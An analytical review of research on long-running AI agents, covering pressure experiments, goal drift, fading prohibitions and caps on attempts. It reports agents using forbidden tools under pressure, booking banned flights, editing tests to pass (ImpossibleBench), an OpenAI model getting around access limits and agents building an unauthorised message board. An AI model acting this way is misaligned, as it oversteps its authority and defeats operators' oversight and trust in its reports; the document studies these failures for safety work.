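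The same problem applies to finished work. If a team's agents complete 30 code changes a day and an engineer can read 10 properly, the backlog grows by 20 a day. The engineer can keep up only by spending a third as long on each change, so faster agents may lead to less careful review.

### Which loads a rate limit relieves

A limit on requests to the model reduces the load on the servers. If it keeps demand safely below capacity, the requests that get through will wait less and time out less often, though the answers should be no better. Some agents will have to wait for permission to send a request, but a harness can schedule work around a known limit more easily than around an overloaded server.

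Limiting the number of calls doesn't relieve an overloaded context and may make it worse. An operator with 1,000 reviews to sort and an allowance of 100 calls can put ten in each prompt, which most models should manage. With only two calls, the operator has to put 500 in each, well into the range where Chen's models were failing. Hospitals had a similar problem when they shortened shifts without hiring more staff. Preventing overload requires a limit on the number of rules or items in each prompt, which usually means making more calls.

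To protect reviewers from overload, it makes more sense to limit approval requests than model calls, because an agent can read 1,000 files without needing anyone's approval, or send 50 approval requests in 50 calls. The effect depends on what happens to requests over the limit. If those actions go ahead anyway, the operator has removed the check on them, but if they wait until the next day, the reviewer has time to recover. Turan's model cannot be used to estimate how much this would help, because its reviewer never recovers, but breaks did help Mackworth's observers.

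Waiting also works only if the reviewer can catch up. If agents send 200 requests a day and one person can carefully judge 50, the operator needs three more reviewers, fewer agents, or a list of harmless actions that agents may take without asking.

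## Deadlines, threats and repetitive work

Pressure might lead an agent to break a rule it would otherwise keep, even when it has a short list of rules, a nearly empty context and an attentive reviewer. For example, it may be told that the client will leave at noon unless it fixes a bug. People often face pressure and long hours together, so it is hard to tell which caused the harm. Researchers can separate the two in agents by applying pressure before the agent has done any real work.

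### Forbidden tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether pressure makes agents use tools that their instructions forbid. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources without permission. In each scenario, the agent has a job and two tools that could finish it, one permitted and one forbidden. The agent's instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would do. The tools are simulated, so no harm follows.

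Every correct call to the permitted tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in its own call. After 12 turns, or sooner if it gives up, the agent receives a message pressing it to finish. Up to eleven more follow at similar intervals, each stronger than the last. The early messages are automated notifications, and later ones come from senior executives and board members. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

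Each run used one of six kinds of pressure, and each kind had five components. The table below gives one component of each kind, with its mildest and strongest levels, and the average share of scenarios in which the 12 models used the forbidden tool.

| Kind of pressure | Mildest level | Strongest level | Used the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Deadline more than six months away | Deadline less than an hour away | 46.4% |
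| Money | Revenue down 1–5% | Revenue down more than 95% | 49.0% |
| Scarce resources | 95–99% of processing power left | Less than 1% left | 48.2% |
| Threats to the agent | 1–10% risk of replacement | 85–99% risk | 45.3% |
| Offers of power | Influence over less than 5% of the organisation | Influence over 99.9% | 42.8% |
| Weak oversight | 80–99% of actions reviewed | Review only after a catastrophe | 48.2% |

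The last two are closer to temptation than to what people usually call pressure, but the rates are all similar, and a threat of replacement had about the same effect as a deadline.

On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before the first pressure message and 46.9% by the end of the sequence. A model's rate before pressure did not reliably predict its rate under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 3.6% to 12.2%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 3.7% to 77.8%. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the increase.

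However, the average without pressure covers runs of at most 12 turns, while the average under pressure covers runs of up to 156. Some of the rise therefore comes from models having more chances to use the forbidden tool. GPT-4o used it in 4.7% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.1% by the end. If its chance of doing so had stayed at 4.7% in each of the 13 stages, it would have reached 46.5% without any effect from pressure.

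The timing gives better evidence. Calculated from the published shares, GPT-4o's hazard rate was about 4% in the calm stage, 11% after the first pressure message and 2% to 6% after each later one. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from about 4% to 28% after the first message. Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 4% and then fell, so the pressure may have added little for that model. The increases in the other two could also have another cause, because an agent spends part of the calm stage gathering the information that the permitted tool needs and may discover only near the end of that stage that the tool doesn't work. A comparison group that received a neutral "please continue" instead of each pressure message would have separated the effect of pressure from the effect of discovering the broken tool.

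Most of the failures came early. Averaged over the models, 35% of failures happened before any pressure message, 23% after the first and only 1.4% after the twelfth. The most tempting scenarios drop out first, as the hard tasks do in METR's data, so the decline doesn't mean that agents get used to pressure. But at least two-thirds of the failures came within the first 36 turns. At three seconds a turn, that is less than two minutes of work, which is shorter than any plausible limit on working time.

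When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left its description and the warnings unchanged, the average rate rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the full sequence of pressure had raised the rate only from 7.8% to 15.8%, but the harmless name raised it to 59.3%.

These rates don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because the agents had no permitted way to finish and any that gave up got a message to carry on. An agent that refused 11 times and then gave in counts the same as one that gave in at once. All 12 models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

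### Urgency and blocked routes

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents urgent tasks that they could not complete within the rules. In one example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without air travel, and the request stressed urgency. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, tried several alternatives, and then decided to book a flight "as an exception". In the control version, which had the same ban and the same late trains but no urgent wording, it apologised and refused.

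The researchers took 1,000 tasks from three existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, added 50 medical scenarios of their own, and gave agents low-pressure and high-pressure versions. Their main measure was safety adherence, the share of the applicable rules that an agent followed at each step, averaged over the run. Under high pressure, it fell for all five models. GPT-4o's dropped from 71% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 69% to 47%.

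Jiang and Tang interpret this as agents trading safety for getting the job done. That fits GPT-4o, which reached the goal 69% of the time under pressure, up from 61%, and Llama-3-70B, whose rate rose slightly. It doesn't fit the other three models, which followed fewer rules and also reached the goal less often. The measure of success is also mixed, because it counts a well-explained refusal of an impossible task as a success.

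They also had GPT-4o score the agents' written reasoning from 0 to 5 for rationalisation, meaning arguments for setting a rule aside. GPT-4o's own reasoning scored 4.6, while that of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored only 1.6. Many of the small model's violations seemed to come from losing track of a rule instead of arguing against it. The scores agreed with the majority of three human judges in 92% of a sample of 300. But as the paper acknowledges, a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal what produced its action, so an argument for breaking a rule may just as easily be a result of the choice to break it as the cause.

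The researchers tried three remedies on some of the models. The first was to repeat the safety rules prominently in the instructions, and the second was to have the agent criticise its own plan before acting. The third, which they call pressure isolation, uses one model call to turn the user's request and any error messages into a neutral summary, and another to plan from that summary alone. The table below shows safety adherence under low and then high pressure.

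| | No remedy | Repeated rules | Self-criticism | Pressure isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% → 55% | 68% → 51% | 71% → 53% | 71% → 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 47% | not reported | not reported | 68% → 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% → 33% | 52% → 41% | 46% → 33% | 40% → 35% |

The paper recommends isolation over instructions because isolation reduced the drop for all three models, but the results don't fully support that recommendation. Isolation clearly helped Gemini, but GPT-4o gained less than two percentage points under pressure. Qwen3-32B's drop shrank mainly because the model did worse in calm conditions with isolation, and its adherence under pressure was higher when the rules were repeated instead.

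More than half of Gemini's drop and nearly nine-tenths of GPT-4o's remained even with isolation. These results therefore can't establish that urgent wording caused most of the rule-breaking. Isolation may also not remove all the pressure, because an agent planning a trip to Tokyo has to know that the traveller must arrive by 9.

Jiang and Tang call the conflict between a goal and the permitted ways of reaching it "agentic pressure". They attribute this pressure to the situation in which the agent has to choose, and deny that it is a psychological state of the model. Two agents that run on the same model can be under different pressure if one still has a permitted way to reach its goal and the other has run out of them. The paper also describes models as "consciously" overriding rules, which is hard to reconcile with that denial, although its measurements don't depend on the word.

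### Repeated rejection

An agent can also face a manager who keeps sending its work back. Free Systems, a research lab that the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall launched in late 2025, studied this in an experiment by Imas, Hall and Nguyen. As Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* explains, each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions in every combination:

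- Half the agents had their work accepted quickly, with clear feedback. The other half did "grinding" work, in which the manager rejected adequate summaries five or six times and said only that they still didn't fully meet the rubric.
- Pay was equal, unequal because of performance, unequal because of a coin toss, or skewed towards a system that a human operated.
- The manager was either respectful or curt.
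- Half the agents heard nothing about consequences, and the other half heard that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

Each agent then answered a political questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7. After grinding work, all three models were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system. The largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also expressed more support for redistribution and trade unions, and agreed more strongly that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. The other two models showed no such differences. Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference, and Free Systems identifies the kind of work as the main cause.

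The shifts were small, at 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest standardised effect was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose average fell by 0.6 standard deviations (d = −0.6), where the standard deviation is the usual spread between sessions. Such a small shift can be that large in standardised terms only if the model gives nearly the same answers each time. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random session with grinding work would show less faith in the system than a random session with light work about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the work made no difference.

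The term "overwork" overstates this condition, since five or six revisions of one summary probably take an agent minutes. The grinding sessions also combined repetition, extra text and unexplained rejection, any of which might have caused the shift. To separate these factors, the researchers could have asked one group for six summaries and accepted them all, and rejected another group's work six times with reasons.

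The experiment measured what agents wrote in a questionnaire and in short opinion pieces, but not whether their summaries got worse or whether they ignored instructions. Free Systems suggests that an agent that considers the system unfair might shirk or even sabotage its work, but didn't test this. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that the lab still wants to connect the attitudes to behaviour, for example by finding out whether they would change how an agent summarises the news.

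A follow-up of 320 sessions tested whether the shift could last beyond a single session. Agents wrote a brief note for a "future instance" of themselves that would work in a different setting. The notes were rarely political but almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "look for mechanisms of recourse or dialogue" in any new environment. New agents then read the notes and did only light work, but those that read notes from grinding sessions still gave answers shifted in the same direction.

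Clearing an agent's context would remove the rejections, but a handoff note could bring back some of their effect. Free Systems describes this follow-up as preliminary, and its instructions made the result more likely by requiring agents to record the most important things they had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites comments on the manager. A handoff that only lists completed work and failing tests would give agents less opportunity to make such comments.

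The researchers describe the agents as role-playing. Models learn from a lot of human writing, including many complaints about pointless work, and Hall told Gilson that the overworked agents adopted the persona of a typical Reddit user who is sceptical of American capitalism. This resembles self-conditioning, except that a transcript full of arbitrary rejections may lead to a complaint instead of another error. This explanation does not require the model to be tired or resentful.

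Role-play could still affect an agent's decisions, for instance if it judged insurance claims while in such a persona. But the researchers caution against broad conclusions from one early study in which the models differed. Some of the agents' writing also showed they knew they were in an experiment, so agents in real jobs may respond differently.

### Pressure and working time

In these experiments, the pressure came from a message's wording, the stakes it described or a demand the agent couldn't meet within the rules. All of these can arise within minutes of an agent starting work. The deadlines in PropensityBench were only text, so an agent could be told it had less than an hour left whether it had been running for one minute or ten.

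Long work might still make agents more sensitive to pressure, but none of the three studies sent the same message early and late in a run. PropensityBench always sent its mildest message first and its strongest last, so its results can't separate the effect of a message's strength from the effect of its timing. In a fair test, all agents would have the same task and the same time left, but some would learn at step 10 and others at step 1,000 that the client leaves at noon. If both groups broke the rules equally often, the amount of work already done would not matter.

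In a preliminary test, Jiang and Tang extended travel-planning runs from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50 and gave the agents no corrections. The agents met fewer of the requirements, even without urgent messages. Jiang and Tang interpret this as pressure that builds up by itself. A longer context, accumulated errors, goal drift or the greater number of steps at which an agent could break a requirement could equally explain it.

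A longer run can contribute indirectly by giving an agent more chances to reach a dead end. The Tokyo agent had to make several searches before it knew that no train would work. But the task caused the dead end. If the operator stopped the agent and started a fresh one, the new agent would face the same ban and the same trains, with less time before 9 a.m.

A time limit can itself be a source of pressure, and a second paper from the same group offers a way to think about when. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, which appeared in September 2026, repeat the March results and add a theory. In simplified notation, the pressure on an agent is

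P = σ((W / r) × M)

W is the work that remains, r is the resources the agent has left, such as steps or minutes, and M is a multiplier for urgent language, equal to 1 if there is none. The function σ describes how susceptible a particular model is to pressure. In the theory, an agent breaks a rule when P exceeds a fixed penalty for doing so. Jiang and colleagues intend the formula as a conceptual aid, not for calculations with real values.

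Their formula doesn't support their argument that pressure rises in any run as its budget runs down, even if nothing goes wrong, because W, the remaining work, also shrinks as the agent makes progress. An agent with 40 steps of work and a budget of 50 starts with a ratio of work to budget of 0.8. After 30 useful steps, it has 10 steps of work and 20 steps of budget left, a ratio of 0.5. If the same job needs 60 steps, the ratio starts at 1.2 and reaches 1.5 after 30 steps and 3 after 45. On this account, pressure falls as the agent works if the limit is generous, but if the limit is too tight, pressure rises and is greatest just before the end.

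Nobody has tested that prediction on agents, but truck drivers say that their 14-hour limit encourages speeding. An agent near a tight limit might skip tests or declare an unfinished job done, much as some agents wrap up early when they believe their context is nearly full. An agent would rush in this way only if it knew about the limit or could infer it. A harness that stopped the run without warning would avoid the rush but might leave a file half edited.

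An operator can reduce pressure more directly than by shortening the run. In the Tokyo case, the operator could accept a later arrival, permit the flight, or tell the agent from the start that it may report that no allowed route exists. The last option takes almost no effort, though none of these experiments tested it. In PropensityBench, agents could give up, but they then received a more insistent message from someone more senior.

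## Longer runs and the chance of unauthorised acts

An agent might commit more out-of-scope acts during long runs even when nobody is pressuring it, either because it loses track of its goal or rules or because it has more chances to overstep. Starting a new run may fix the first problem, but the agent will still have chances to overstep.

### Goal drift

The most studied change is goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal its operator set. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it in a simulated investment firm, where the agent traded shares once a quarter. Its goal might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In the hardest tests, the researchers also told it to pursue profit first and return to the environmental goal once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000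 tokens.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for wrong purchases in all its 240 runs, and under the most difficult conditions it kept only a few shares it should have sold. The other models also did worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones.

To test whether distance from the instructions caused the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they restored the simulation's messages but replaced all the agent's actions with random text, drift increased with the number of these random examples. This suggests that agents copy whatever pattern of behaviour their context contains, much as models with self-conditioning copy their own errors.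 However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive.

Newer models are harder to divert from their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) sent agents in the same simulation 30 quarters of emails and news urging them to abandon their goal of maximising profit. Apart from minor fluctuations, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B did not drift.

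The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters and drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the inherited history included a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 recovered every time. Most models drifted more after that phase than after a 16-quarter one.

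"Drift" is a slightly misleading word for some of this, because after the 32-quarter phase most models recognised the right goal and invested each quarter's new money correctly. They failed to move the old money out of the shares that GPT-4o mini had bought, and clearing the context would not have sold those shares. The takeover test relied on a single history from GPT-4o mini, which each model continued ten times, and a different history might have had a different effect. In another simulation, where agents decided the order in which emergency room patients were seen, most of the models recovered from the history they inherited.

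Clear instructions helped in both studies. When Arike and colleagues told agents they had a "one and only" goal, drift under pressure fell significantly for every model. In the other study, GPT-5-mini was given GPT-4o mini's history and recovered perfectly only when its instructions stated that its whole budget, including the shares it already held, had to serve the goal.

### Rules that fade

An agent can keep its goal and still forget what it must not do to reach it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested models' compliance with rules at six points between turn 5 and turn 25, usually with 30 trials at each. Like Mackworth's test, it compared early and late performance. Models became worse at obeying prohibitions in later turns but kept following rules that required an action. This is worrying because most limits on an agent's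 authority are prohibitions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported a similar problem in the company's own models, which were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. A model that OpenAI trained specifically to remember them stayed aligned for longer. The company published no figures for the decline or the improvement, but if its account is right, developers can reduce this kind of forgetting without shortening the run.

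Compaction can remove a rule altogether. *The Horizon Gap* explains that a summary designed to keep whatever helps with the task can leave out a prohibition that hasn't come up yet.

Losing a rule does harm only if the agent has an opportunity to break it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues that varied rule degradation and opportunity separately over 1,200 runs. Agents acted outside their limits in 55% of runs when their rules had degraded and they had an opportunity to do so. The rate was below 10% in each of the other combinations. In ten further high-risk settings, restoring the original rule reduced the rate from 62% to zero, although the opportunity remained.

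### Persistence

OpenAI attributes the unwanted acts in its report mainly to persistence, not fatigue. The company had trained a model to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes got around the technical limits on what it could access, in one case after an hour of trying. Earlier models had stopped at such obstacles and returned to the user. OpenAI argues that the persistence that lets the new model solve difficult problems also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted.

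This account covers a few cases and gives no rates, so it can't show that the chance of an unwanted act per attempt stayed the same. But nothing in it suggests the model had deteriorated by the end of the hour. A less persistent model would have been safer because it would have given up sooner.

OpenAI paused access, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt it. Reviewing single actions had not been enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve. When the company replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. The remedies it listed did not include a shorter time limit.

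If longer runs are more dangerous because they give an agent more chances to break a rule, the length of a run is only a rough measure of the danger. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts safety-critical opportunities, the occasions on which an agent could break a rule that still applies. The risk builds up over these occasions as the risk of a fatal mistake does over steps, so a 1% chance of a violation on each occasion means a 63% chance of at least one over 100 occasions. An agent that reads 1,000 public web pages may have fewer such occasions than one that makes 20 payments, but a cap on steps would stop the first agent sooner.

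### Finishing, stopping or overstepping

Extra attempts also give an agent more chances to finish the job or give up, which Bouke's competing-hazards model takes into account. At each attempt, the agent finishes the task within its authority with probability s, stops safely (declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person, then takes no further action) with probability g, or commits an out-of-scope act with probability e. If none of these happens, the agent tries again.

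The total chance that the run ends at any given attempt is h = s + g + e. A run reaches attempt t with probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), so the chance of an out-of-scope act at exactly that attempt is e(1 − h)^(t − 1). Adding these chances up over K attempts gives

F(K) = (e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

As K grows, F approaches e/h. The risk in an unlimited run therefore stays well below certainty if the agent is much more likely to finish or stop than to overstep.

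An operator who will accept a risk of at most ε needs F(K) ≤ ε, which rearranges to (1 − h)^K ≥ 1 − εh/e. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − h), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

K ≤ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)

The largest allowed cap is the right-hand side, rounded down. If ε is at least e/h, the operator needs no cap, because even an unlimited run stays within the tolerance.

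With invented values of s = 0.05, g = 0.04 and e = 0.001, h is 0.091 and an unlimited run has a 1.10% risk. A tolerance of 0.5% gives K ≤ 6.36, so the agent may make at most 6 attempts. If g rises to 0.20, an unlimited run's risk falls to 0.40%, which is within the tolerance, so no cap is needed. The table below shows how runs end in these cases and what happens if a program automatically restarts capped runs.

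| | Finished | Stopped safely | Out-of-scope act | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 54.9% | 44.0% | 1.10% | 0% |
| Cap of 6 attempts | 23.9% | 19.2% | 0.48% | 56.4% |
| Cap of 6, with a restart after every cut-off | 54.9% | 44.0% | 1.10% | 0% |
| Cap of 6, with a restart after every cut-off and every safe stop | 98.0% | 0% | 1.96% | 0% |
| No cap, g raised to 0.20 | 19.9% | 79.7% | 0.40% | 0% |

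The cap more than halves the risk, but automatic restarts undo this because each one gives the agent back the attempts that the cap took away. The risk for the task is 0.75% by the end of the second run, 0.90% by the end of the third, and eventually the same 1.10% as with no cap. Restarting after safe stops as well raises the risk further, because it removes the most common harmless ending apart from success.

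Every row has one out-of-scope act for every 50 finished tasks, because that ratio is always s/e. So if the chances are constant, neither a cap nor a greater readiness to stop makes the finished work safer. Both reduce the risk by leaving more tasks undone. That helps if a person takes over the remaining tasks or the operator drops them, but not if another agent of the same kind gets them.

Selective stopping can do better than this. On an impossible task, s is zero, so an agent that gives up loses no useful work. With g at 0.04, an unlimited attempt at an impossible task has a 2.4% chance of ending in an out-of-scope act. If the agent never stops and nobody stops it, the chance is 100%, however small e is.

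The right cap depends heavily on e, which is hard to measure. With the original s and g, doubling e from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the cap from 6 attempts to 2, while halving it to 0.0005 raises the cap to 24. At 0.00045, no cap is needed. Yet if e is 0.001, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no out-of-scope acts.

The tolerance also applies to only one run. If 100 agents each work on a separate task under the six-attempt cap, and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one oversteps is 38%.

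An operator can reduce e without changing the agent. Bouke divides e into the chance that the agent attempts an out-of-scope act and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Bouke cites one set of runs by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, where agents attempted forbidden actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the invented example, blocking half of the attempts would raise the allowance from 6 attempts to 24.

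### The record so far

Bouke also audited 22 incident reports and 102 multi-step safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. According to thirteen of the incident reports, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. Five don't address the matter. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task and then tried to give up seven more times, but a misconfiguration kept the run going, so its effective g was zero.

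At least six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its authority. The most striking figure comes from an OpenAI evaluation in which agents set up an unauthorised message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. If they had discussed 100 tasks, that would be 93 of the 198 unsolved ones (47%) but only 7 of the other 700 (1%). A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

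(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents probably made many more attempts at tasks they couldn't solve, and an agent that has solved a task has little reason to ask others about it, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents were 47 times as likely to overstep at each attempt. A task that no model has solved may also still be possible. The ratio is still a good reason to check whether a task is feasible before letting an agent work on it all night.

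In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's environment let an out-of-scope act take effect. This figure can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail, because few people report attempts that a safeguard blocked. The audit also involved a good deal of judgment. When a second person reread the incident reports, the two readers agreed on whether the task had been feasible only 55% of the time. Most of the disagreements arose because one of them recorded "unknown".

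The 102 evaluations are little help in choosing a cap. Of these, 87 recorded out-of-scope effects or violations of a task's specification, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 did both. In 79, running out of attempts counted as an ordinary failure. None published everything needed to estimate s, g and e, so an operator using Bouke's formula would have to collect the data from its own agents.

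### Permission to give up

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran the best experiment on giving agents a way to stop. They took existing coding problems and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. They instructed agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any agent that passed the tests had therefore cheated, for example by editing them or writing code that detected them.

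GPT-5 cheated on 54% of a set of 349 altered software bugs, and o3 on 49%, when agents that failed the tests were told so and had to continue. When agents could instead submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run immediately, cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, with only a small loss of performance on the original, solvable problems. Claude Opus 4.1 benefited much less.

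Bouke points out that the exit may also have changed what the agents attempted while they were still working, so a higher g may not explain the whole improvement. The effect is useful to an operator either way. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing up to ten submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%, while the success rate on solvable problems rose from 80% to 83%. If each submission had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten would have produced a rate of 98%. Whether an agent cheated seems to have depended mainly on the model and the task. Limiting agents to one submission would have prevented much less cheating than the exit did for GPT-5 and o3. However, agents could take many steps before their first submission, so the experiment didn't test a cap on steps.

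### Testing the constant rate

Bouke's formula for the cap assumes that s, g and e don't change during a run. The results on prohibitions suggest that e can rise. Bouke also cites work by Huang and colleagues in which research agents attempted more shortcuts over successive rounds of feedback.

Other failures come very early, as many did in *PropensityBench*, so even a short run can be dangerous. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analysed 170 unsafe runs by 12 models. In 93 of them (55%), the first unsafe behaviour came within the agent's first two turns. The sample includes only unsafe runs, and in many of them an attacker was pressing the agent, so it can't be used to estimate the risk at each turn in ordinary work.

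*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports the largest step-by-step measurement, using an adaptation of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on children's patience. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the game, or keep waiting for two. Across 84,540 runs, about 6% of agents took the marshmallow at the first step. If that rate had stayed constant, 72% would have taken it by the end, but only about one in six did.

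Much of this decline may come from mixing different kinds of agents, as with the easy and hard tasks in METR's data. Some agents were told to act as children, which greatly increased their odds of taking the marshmallow, and impatient agents dropped out first. The pattern also varied by model. The rate was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku and highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while Llama-3.1-8B had both an early and a late peak.

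Agents that gave in during the last six steps cited exhaustion, boredom or the effort of waiting in about 20% of their explanations, compared with 11% overall. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely reproduced the way people write about self-control, and that such explanations fit a long wait. They don't interpret the pattern as real depletion. The game is also an imperfect stand-in for unauthorised acts, because its rules allowed agents to take the marshmallow at any time.

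A cap, like a deadline, may also change how an agent behaves if the agent knows about it. Bouke therefore warns against applying rates measured under one limit to a different limit, and proposes running the same tasks both with the limit disclosed to the agent and with it hidden. Of the 102 evaluations in the audit, 90 include no information on whether the agent knew its limit.

If most of the risk comes in the first few attempts, a cap that leaves the agent time for any useful work comes too late to prevent it, and each restart may repeat the most dangerous part of the run. A cap can help if the risk rises during the run. Suppose s and g are as before, but e is 0.0002 for the first ten attempts and 0.002 after that. An unlimited run then has a 0.98% chance of an out-of-scope act. Stopping the run after ten attempts and starting again, as often as necessary, reduces the total chance to 0.22%,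 provided each fresh start returns the agent to the lower rate.

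## Fresh starts and handoffs

A context reset might bring an agent's error rate back down to a safer level, because it removes old mistakes, failed attempts and outdated copies of files from the context. A reset resembles rest in this respect, but unlike a rested driver, who still remembers the route, the agent has only what somebody wrote down.

### How a reset works

Suppose the agent from the online-shop example has to rebuild the whole shop, a job of several hundred steps. After a hundred steps, the harness stops the agent at a convenient point, such as the end of a feature. The agent writes a handoff note that lists what it has finished, what it tried without success and what comes next. The harness then clears the context and starts a new agent with the instructions and the note. The new agent reads the note, opens the files it needs, runs the tests to check that the note matches the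 code, and carries on.

Much of a good handoff is structured files and code rather than prose. According to a talk page from AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's coding harness of November 2025 turned a request, such as one for a Slack clone, into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passed its tests. The harness also kept a progress file, a code repository and a start-up script. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026), calls every new context window "amnesia" and credits this kind of structure with overcoming it.

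In practice, compaction, which continues the same run from a summary, overlaps with fresh starts and handoffs. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026) calls for a summary "for another agent that will resume the original task". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, Hermes, ends its session at every compaction and opens a new session linked to the old one.

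Which text is kept matters more than whether developers call the result the same agent, because the model itself retains nothing between calls. *RECAP* keeps the original task and the latest step alongside the summary, and Hermes stores the whole history where the agent can search it. Other harnesses keep only the summary and some general instructions.

### Anthropic's long coding runs

An Anthropic engineer's account of building whole applications with Claude, which InfoQ covered in April 2026, shows how quickly the need for resets can change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction alone didn't fix this, so the harness used resets. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran the whole build in one session with automatic compaction. The harness still divided the work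 into "sprints" of one feature each.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the work was no longer divided into sprints either. The builder worked coherently for over two hours on a browser-based music production program. The whole job, including planning and checking, took about four hours and cost $124.

The result still had serious gaps. A separate agent, the evaluator, clicked through the program and found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline or open controls for the instruments. After a round of repairs, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. Anthropic doesn't report when the builder skipped these features, so the gaps aren't evidence that its work got worse during the run. A reset might not have helped, since the new agent could have believed a note saying that recording was finished.

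Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was easier than making the builder self-critical. The evaluator still needed several rounds of tuning. In early runs, it identified real faults and then approved the work anyway.

These are a developer's case reports about its own products, not controlled trials. The engineer compared two setups, using Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. The agent working alone produced games that didn't respond to the controls, while the full harness produced a playable one. But the harness cost over 20 times as much and added a planner and an evaluator, and neither setup used resets. The account includes no comparison of one model on the same jobs with and without resets, over enough runs to tell a real difference from luck.

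### Limits that agents believe in

The early finishing that Anthropic saw in Sonnet 4.5 is called context anxiety. Cognition encountered it when moving its coding agent, Devin, to the same model. Sonnet 4.5 tracks its available tokens, a feature that Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* presents as an advantage. According to Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining space were very precise but consistently too low.

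Telling the model at the start not to rush wasn't enough, so Cognition repeated the reminder at the end of the prompt. It also switched on a window of a million tokens but capped use at 200,000, so that the same 150,000 tokens of context would fill 15% of the window instead of 75%. Cognition reports that the model then behaved normally, but it gives no figures, and the larger window was a test feature that might have changed other things. If Cognition is right, a limit can lower the quality of an agent's work without ever being reached, because the agent acts as if it is about to run out of room.

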